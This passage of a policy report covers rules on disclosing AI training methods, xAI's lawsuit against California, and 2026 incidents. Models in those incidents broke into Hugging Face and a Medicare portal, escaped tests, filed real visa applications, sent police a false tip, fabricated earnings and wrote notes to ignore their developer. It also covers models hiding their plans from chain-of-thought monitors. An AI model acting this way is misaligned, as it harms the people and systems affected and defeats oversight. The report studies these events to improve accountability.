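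In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a training summary, about copyright. In Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), a Commission spokesman said the requests also covered how companies train their models. He may have meant little more than the data summaries and copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another that carries a fine for failing to answer.

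The AI Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, did not postpone any of this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028. While lawmakers were negotiating the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

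### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a public summary similar to the EU's but applies to many more companies. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system also counts as a developer. The main exceptions are for systems that serve only security purposes, operate aircraft, or are available only to federal bodies for national security or defence.

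The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website. The statute lists twelve items, among them:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, where general ranges are enough for the number
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
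- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

Many of these are yes-or-no questions, so a developer can truthfully answer that its data include copyrighted works without naming any. The statute does not require developers to disclose how much computation the training took, what it rewarded or how they trained the model to be safe. It does not provide for a regulator to receive a more detailed version in confidence, and it has no express exemption for trade secrets, which is one reason xAI has challenged it in court. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair competition.

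### State laws on frontier safety

California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It imposes heavier duties on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects the weights of unreleased models and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover risks from models it uses only internally.

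A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps it took under its framework. None of these items covers training data, rewards or stages of training. The statute mentions reinforcement learning only in counting computation towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

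A developer may volunteer information about training in its framework, for instance by promising to test a model at certain points during a training run. The law gives such a promise some force, because large developers must follow their frameworks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. They also send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, regular summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. These summaries need not explain how the company made the model.

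New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to the California law. From 1 January 2027, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. Earlier versions of the bill also focused on safety plans and test results, and had no stronger duty to disclose training methods than the final law.

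Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could learn more about training than the public does if they ask for the records behind a developer's safety claims. How much they will see won't be clear until the first audits.

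### The lapsed federal duty

The US government once required developers to report on training before a model was finished. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and collect information for national defence. Companies had to report any current or planned training that would use more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. No publicly known model had reached the higher threshold when Biden signed the order.

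The order also required developers to report who held the weights, how they protected the weights and the training process from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make it fail or cause harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Only the government received this information. The order did not directly require developers to report datasets or reward signals, but it would have alerted officials to a large training run early enough to ask about them.

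In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made reporting under the order a regular procedure. Each quarter, companies would have told the bureau about large training runs they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies at first.

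The rule never became final. Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the proposal, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to determine which developers must publish safety documents, but crossing it no longer triggers a report on the training run itself.

### What one developer would have to disclose

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU's code and releases a closed model in the EU and the US in February 2027. It trained the model on 23 trillion tokens of text, using 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has found that a grader could read 5% of the model's chains of thought, and that some practice tasks rewarded guessing passwords. The table shows what the EU and US rules above would require.

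| Training fact | Who must receive it | In what detail |
|---|---|---|
| Types and sources of data | Public | General description, with large public datasets named |
| Most heavily crawled websites | Public | Top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Amount of text | Public, and AI Office on request | "More than 10 trillion tokens" for the public; 2.3 × 10¹³ for the AI Office |
| Proportions of each data source | Nobody | No standard question; the AI Office could ask specially |
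| Computing power | AI Office, on request | 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations; the public can infer only that it exceeds 10²⁶ |
| Energy used in training | AI Office, on request | Measured or estimated total |
| Training stages and aims | AI Office | High-level description in the Model Report; about 400 words more on request |
| Grader's access to chains of thought | Probably AI Office | In the Model Report, if the developer recognises that it weakens monitoring |
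| Tasks that rewarded guessing passwords | Possibly AI Office | In the Model Report, if the developer considers them relevant to systemic risk |
| Reward code and instructions for human raters | Nobody | The AI Office could demand them to check compliance |
| Abandoned training runs | Nobody | No standard question |

If the developer kept the same model for its own research and never released it, most entries in the table would be "Nobody". The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and the American duties to publish data summaries and transparency reports also depend on release. California would still receive a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was also an unreleased internal model, so OpenAI could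 have kept the reward for breaking into a testing interface secret without breaching any of these routine disclosure rules.

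## Arguments for and against compulsory disclosure of training methods

Current law lets developers keep most facts about training rewards to themselves unless the EU's AI Office asks for them. Supporters of stronger rules want to require more disclosure. Opponents object mainly to publication, so some of their objections are weaker if only a regulator or a few researchers receive the information. Most of the public debate has been about training data, because California's AB 2013 covers data and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging that law in court. Arguments about data don't always apply to rewards and safety training.

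### The case for compulsion

Supporters argue that outsiders can't check safety claims without some facts about training, such as whether a model was trained on similar tests. A group of AI researchers and two nonprofits made a version of this argument to the appeals court in xAI's case. They said that keeping training data secret can hide personal or illegal material, as well as benchmark contamination, where the data includes the test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

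xAI's answer is that people should judge a model by its performance. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company pointed to results it publishes on political bias and on how its models respond when someone asks for a wrong answer. Tests do catch many faults without any knowledge of training. Outside evaluators discovered that Claude Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment, for example. But a model that has learned to hide its plans from a grader could also pass a safety test that relies on reading its plans, and the score wouldn't reveal the problem.

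Developers also use similar methods, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. Once Anthropic disclosed that some computer-use tasks had rewarded models for guessing credentials, other developers could check their own tasks for the same fault. Developers could instead warn each other privately, which would be quicker than a public filing and less useful to attackers. However, they would choose what to share and with whom, and their customers might hear nothing.

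Competition is the main reason to doubt that voluntary disclosure will last. A developer that publishes a useful method or an embarrassing fault puts itself at a disadvantage and helps its rivals. Wan and colleagues, who compile the annual transparency index, suggest that the big developers disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. A legal duty would require the same disclosure from every competitor it covers.

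Some developers volunteer important facts about training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the company had put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought of two open-weight models, so that others could monitor their reasoning. Anthropic has disclosed several training errors. Either company could stop volunteering such facts at any time. But compulsory disclosure could discourage voluntary disclosure, because lawyers may advise a company to answer the required questions and volunteer nothing else.

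Copyright holders and business customers have different reasons to want disclosure. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on one of her drawings. A summary under AB 2013 might give her a dataset and a collection period to check, but not a searchable list of works. In *What data was your AI trained on?* (Tech Policy Press), a legal advocacy group argued that companies using AI hiring tools can't assess their own legal exposure without some transparency.

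xAI pointed out that courts can already examine training data in copyright cases, under protective orders that keep it from the public. That helps people who have already sued, but the illustrator needs some reason to suspect Grok before she can bring a case. Her claim is a good reason to disclose data sources, but it doesn't obviously give her a right to see the reward code.

### Trade secrets and lost investment

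xAI's case for secrecy starts from the premise that a model is only as good as its data. Good data is expensive to find, and rivals would quickly acquire any source they learned they were missing. The company gives the example of a legal AI model. Every developer might use the courts' own websites, but one that also assembled a private collection of legal briefs could gain an advantage, which it would lose if it had to name the collection. xAI makes the same argument about the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. If companies can't protect such information, it argues, they will invest less in finding it.

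California replies that a general description is enough and that xAI has not identified any particular secret the law would expose, according to Popular AI. xAI posted a summary before the law took effect, and told the court that the summary revealed no trade secrets but that the state might find it insufficient. A developer can evidently publish something without revealing its secrets, but whether that is enough to comply is part of the dispute.

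The commercial argument against compulsory disclosure is much stronger for successful methods than for faults. DeepSeek published its full reinforcement learning algorithm with R1, and developers elsewhere adopted it. This sped up research, but it also showed that rivals use what a company publishes. Because so much of a model's capability now comes from post-training, a reward design that works may be worth as much as a rare dataset. Faults like those Anthropic disclosed are worth far less to a rival.

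### Foreign rivals and copied models

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. It is common and often legitimate, but companies can also use it to copy a competitor's model without permission. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

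According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They send requests through proxies known as "transfer stations", which get round geographic restrictions, and switch automatically to another route if the model's developer blocks one. They also check the quality of the answers, in case the model's developer has deliberately made them worse. The agencies say that this makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

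Opponents of disclosure can reasonably argue that companies this determined would exploit any published detail. For example, a description of OpenAI's practice tasks could help a copier choose which questions to send to OpenAI's models. But distillation depends mostly on access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, attributes the copy's abilities partly to how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power it has. The three immediate steps the agencies recommend to developers are to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with other companies; none of these steps is to publish less about training.

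Full chains of thought are a more serious concern, because copiers can train on them directly. Both the agencies and the Frontier Model Forum describe attempts to extract them. A law that made developers publish large samples of reasoning text would therefore help copiers, but one that made developers state whether they had scored the reasoning during training would not.

Compulsory disclosure could expose some distillation, because the EU's public summary covers training on other companies' models. A company that had distilled Claude would have to admit it, leave the question blank or risk a fine for a false answer. The rule has had little chance to expose distillation so far, since AI Accountability Lab's first count found a summary from only one Chinese developer.

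### Dangerous capabilities and uninformative documents

OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld details of GPT-4's training. A good description of training could help someone build a model for designing weapons or breaking into computers. Few such people could afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but fine-tuning an open-weight model is much cheaper. They would probably benefit most from the specialised data that improved a dangerous ability and the list of documents that safety filters removed. A developer can disclose that it filtered out material on dangerous viruses without publishing the list.

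Descriptions of faults can also help attackers. Someone who knows that training rewarded a model for guessing credentials may try to make it do so. The developer can't quickly remove that tendency from a finished model, but it can add monitors or restrict what the model may do. This is a good reason to allow a short delay before disclosure while the developer puts those protections in place.

xAI also complains about the work involved. It says that it would have to locate and summarise information about the datasets behind every model it has released since 2022, for consumers who would rather know how well the models perform. The summaries that companies have posted support part of this complaint. OpenAI's California disclosure groups the data for its various systems into a few broad sources, such as public material and synthetic data, according to Popular AI. A customer choosing between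 two OpenAI models would learn little from it. But the law's broad questions are partly to blame. A narrow question with a definite answer would cost less to answer and be harder to evade.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. It made three constitutional claims:

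- **Compelled speech.** The law makes xAI publish information it would rather keep private. xAI also argues that the law discriminates by viewpoint, because supporters hoped that disclosure would reveal biased data.
- **Taking of property.** Trade secrets are property, and publication destroys their value. The government must pay for property it takes, but AB 2013 offers no compensation.
- **Vagueness.** The law doesn't define "dataset" or specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, so companies can't know whether they have complied.

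The free speech claim depends heavily on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive and which would require California to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. California wants a more lenient test that applies to some plain factual disclosures about products.

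Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. His reasoning appears at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for instance, someone might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. He saw nothing in the law's text aimed at influencing what models say.

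Bernal was inclined toward the lenient test but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing", since later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law required more than necessary. On vagueness, he noted that the law lists required topics after the phrase "high-level summary" and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

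xAI bases its property claim on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data in which the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. But the Court also held that the government did not take Monsanto's property by disclosing data the company had submitted knowing it might be disclosed. That holding weakens the claim for models trained today, because their developers know about AB 2013. A developer has a better argument for a model it released in 2022, two years before California passed the law. xAI can also argue that its situation differs because Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in return for the data.

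xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his own proceedings until the appeal is over.

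A broad ruling for xAI could endanger other laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Campaigners who support AB 2013 told the publication that they expected xAI to lose. Not all free speech advocates side with the company. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that transparency laws can break up large companies' monopolies on information and help people make decisions as consumers and citizens.

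Nine days before the hearing, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. It found that the state could probably make companies disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but probably not emissions by suppliers and customers or assessments of the risks that climate change poses to their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished facts about past operations from predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

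If other judges apply this reasoning to AI, a rule requiring developers to disclose what happened in training would be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to disclose their opinions. Whether a grader read the chain of thought, for example, is a fact about the developer's own operations. SB 53's requirement that large developers summarize their catastrophic risk assessments might be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because those summaries involve predictions.

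The comparison has limits. The climate court was concerned with information for investors, and it credited studies that found that emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). California has no similar evidence yet for the benefits of AB 2013. The climate decision is also preliminary and could be reviewed further.

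### Testing the compromises on one fact

Suppose a developer releases a model and then discovers that, during training, a grader read 5% of the model's chains of thought and gave lower scores to those that mentioned cheating. A bank uses the model as a coding agent and relies on a monitor that reads its reasoning. If the monitor worked as well as the one in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, it would miss about one cheat in 20. But if the model has learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning, the monitor might do no better than one in the same experiment that saw only the model's actions and missed eight in 20. The bank therefore has a strong interest in learning what the developer discovered.

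| Option | What recipients could do with the fact | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Ask for the training logs, request new tests and look for the same fault in other developers' filings | The bank would go on trusting its monitor unless officials warned it |
| Disclosure to vetted researchers | Test whether the model hides its plans, and compare it with a version trained without the fault | Researchers might need permission to warn the bank |
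| Publication of safety-relevant facts only | The bank could watch the agent's actions more closely, and rivals could check their own graders | Outsiders couldn't verify the developer's account |
| Full publication after six months | Researchers could study the method, and the bank could re-examine old logs | The bank would have had no warning for six months |

SB 53 shows how confidential filing can make a law more acceptable to industry. One change that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public documents and into confidential summaries for the state's emergency office (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Only officials who need the summaries may see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. If developers also filed their training methods confidentially, a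 regulator could spot a fault common to several developers without revealing any developer's work to the others. But the regulator would need staff who understand reinforcement learning, because officials who didn't recognise the importance of a warning might do nothing.

Vetted researchers could supply that expertise. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to some data from very large online platforms, which sets a precedent for choosing them through a public process. If developers chose the researchers, they could favour friendly ones. The researchers would also need a right to publish their conclusions, even if they had to keep the reward code secret.

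Limiting disclosure to safety-relevant facts avoids most objections about trade secrets. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose a small set of indicators, so that independent evaluators can track whether models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. It also argues that this would strengthen developers' incentives to keep the reasoning readable. Disclosure can take very little effort, as OpenAI's statement about its open-weight models was one sentence long.

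The question would need careful wording. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, which shaped its chain of thought but didn't directly teach it to hide bad intentions. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't distinguish this from penalising any mention of cheating. It would be better to ask whether any grader could see the reasoning, in what share of training, and what the grader rewarded or penalised. Developers would also have to explain how they checked, since otherwise they could avoid an embarrassing answer by not looking. A fixed list of questions will also miss new kinds of fault. For example, few people would have thought to ask about guessing credentials before Anthropic reported it.

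Delayed disclosure protects commercial secrets, but the information may reach customers too late to be useful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November. With a six-month delay, details of Fable 5.1's training would have come out in March 2027, when many customers might already have stopped using the model. That delay is acceptable for a reward design that interests mainly researchers, but too long for a fact that affects whether a bank can trust its monitor.

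The most defensible compromise combines these options. A developer would publish the basic fact about the chain of thought at release, or soon after discovering it, and give the regulator the logs and reward code needed to check the claim. Researchers could study the details under confidentiality rules, and the developer could publish more of the details once they had lost their commercial value. This wouldn't satisfy xAI, which objects even to high-level summaries of data, but it would keep a developer's most valuable methods out of public view.

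### Leaks and misuse by governments

Confidential filing creates a new target for thieves. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept security assessments and plans that chemical plants were legally required to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied any of them, but the plants could do nothing to protect the information once they had submitted it. A store of reward code from every major developer would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

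Officials may also share information more widely than a developer expects. SB 53 lets them pass incident and whistleblower reports to other parts of government after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A similar rule for training methods would leave a lot to their judgment. A security agency that learned how to make a model misbehave might keep the weakness for its own use instead of helping to fix it.

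Another danger is that officials who knew exactly which answers a developer rewarded could privately press it to change how its model discusses an election or a war. Publishing the developer's training aims offers some protection, because outsiders could notice if the stated aims changed. Officials could inspect the most sensitive material, such as reward code, on the developer's premises and take away only their findings, so the government would hold much less that could be stolen.

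## How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

Between April and August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into or misused real computer systems while their developers or outside contractors were training or testing them. Some of those systems belonged to governments. As far as anyone has disclosed, government agencies learned that an AI model was responsible only when the developers told them, which took two to three months in the two best-documented cases.

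The last column of the table shows how long a developer took to notice an incident and, separately, how long it then took to tell those affected. All dates for the Medicare case except the last are in Australian time.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Government told | Public told | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | July 10–13 | Warning signs in late May and on June 27; break-in recognised July 20 | EU AI Office, date unknown | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | 10 days to notice, 1 day to tell |
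| OpenAI model in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23, by the prime minister | Up to 54 days to notice, at least 29 to tell |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | Unknown | July 30 | About 3 months to notice the earliest, 3 days to tell |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Unknown, probably by late July | Unknown | Mid-September | Time to notice unknown; nearly 2 months to tell the public |
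| Anthropic model's 20 US visa applications | 1 in May, 19 in August | Unknown | Date unknown | October 9 | Unknown |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | Early October | October 9 | About 10 weeks to notice, up to about 2 to tell |

In the four cases with figures for both delays, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to tell anyone about it afterward. How quickly developers notice incidents depends partly on how closely they choose to watch their own tests. But a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting.

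### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents, but those on call decided that the test could continue, Axios reported. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a formal security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not realise the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Five days later, the agents began to break into Hugging Face.

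Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On July 16, it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but could not identify the model powering the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. An official who read that announcement would not have known which developer to call. OpenAI received another alert about its own network on July 19, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

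OpenAI told people within a day of understanding what had happened, but it could have understood much sooner. It later estimated that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before July, OpenAI ran monitors of this kind on many of its training runs, but not on these tests.

The early announcement was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) at first called the research model behind most of the break-in a "pre-release model". A week later, it corrected that description and added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. But other companies could act on the first version before it was corrected. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement.

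Much less is known about what OpenAI told governments. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta also conclude that none of the year's incidents clearly met US state laws' definition of an incident that must be reported. In late August, five weeks after the public announcement, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents.

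### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records, according to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

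Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case that the Australian government later released. The model gained access early on June 19, Australian time (the prime minister gave the US date, June 18). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that the company had started in response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10.

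OpenAI chose to wait those four weeks so that it could finish its investigation and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the company's statement and press reports. Its reason for waiting has some merit, because a half-finished investigation can mislead people. But in July OpenAI had published preliminary findings on Hugging Face within a day and corrected them later.

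The notice was also unreliable, despite the extra time. In the September email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, in the public statement, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to replace the credentials.

OpenAI also sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to a poorly chosen address, an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. The message arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, the same day. The prime minister's office, the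 National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

Services Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams, but the agency did not ask the company for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. A phone call from OpenAI to the signals directorate in August would probably have avoided most of the delay. OpenAI also had a chance to tell the government earlier in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach.

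While officials investigated, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on September 23 (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*), about two weeks after the government learned of it.

OpenAI's review had also found less clear cases at three other Australian public bodies. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. At Victoria's health department, they used an exposed access key to obtain survey statistics, and OpenAI could not tell whether the department had meant the statistics to be accessible. Four notices without such details would have made it hard for officials to see that the Medicare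 case was the urgent one.

### Break-ins during outside tests

Anthropic's case shows that a developer can disclose break-ins by its own models within a week of starting to look for them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives nearly all the dates. Anthropic began its review on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. On Monday it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments the models had been using. It told the public on Thursday, July 30.

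The earliest incidents dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out if OpenAI's announcement hadn't prompted Anthropic to look. It is unknown whether Anthropic also alerted a government in July.

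Gemini's case began similarly. In May, Gemini models got onto the open internet and into three companies' servers during a test run by Irregular, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). A mistake in the test setup was apparently the cause, and the models reportedly took no information. Google notified the three companies and changed its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

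The public heard nothing until mid-September, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment. By Fischer and Presta's count, Google had by then waited nearly two months, so it would have known by the second half of July, around the time Anthropic alerted Irregular. Irregular may then have checked the tests it had run for other clients, but neither the date nor the reason for Google's discovery is certain.

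If Google warned the three companies promptly, its silence probably did them little harm. It mattered more to everyone else, because a government that knew in July that models from two developers had escaped from the same contractor's tests could have asked which other developers used that contractor. Whether Google told any government is unknown.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's next two cases involved government websites but no hacking. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False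 Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when they were discovered, and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site had no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions to the model, which prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention ordinary forms.

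In both cases, a government body held the evidence for weeks without knowing what it was. The tip looked like spam to the police, and they did not pass it to investigators. Only Anthropic could connect it to a test, but it did not notice the tip until late September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time, although *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the police as criticising the company for taking two months to report it. The police had good reason to object to the slow detection too, since a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after the wrong person.

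Anthropic's July review was about cybersecurity tests, which may be why it missed both the first visa application and the tip. The model had sent the tip only five days before the review began. If someone had noticed the application in May, Anthropic might have prevented the 19 that followed in August. A developer that searches for one type of misconduct can honestly report that it found every case and still have other types of misconduct in its logs.

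### What the developers changed

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced deadlines for telling the public about future ones (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one incident, a model that could not find the financial data it needed looked for other people's leaked access keys, then made up a company's earnings. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions in its working notes to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. The earliest incident happened the previous October, about eleven months before the public learned of it. It is not known when OpenAI first became aware of it.

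Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. What happens next depends on how much work the case needs:

- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI publishes it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, the process takes longer. This will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties.

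If an employee thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled, they can take the matter to senior leaders. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though it can delay details for legal or security reasons.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare case by August 12. If it had counted as a minor investigation under these rules from that date, the 12-business-day deadline would have been August 28, almost two weeks before Services Australia received the email. But because the case involved a third party, it would probably have gone into the slower group. The fixed deadlines therefore suit incidents that stay inside OpenAI better than those that affect a government or another company, which may urgently need to act. They are also deadlines for telling the public, and an affected agency needs to be told before then.

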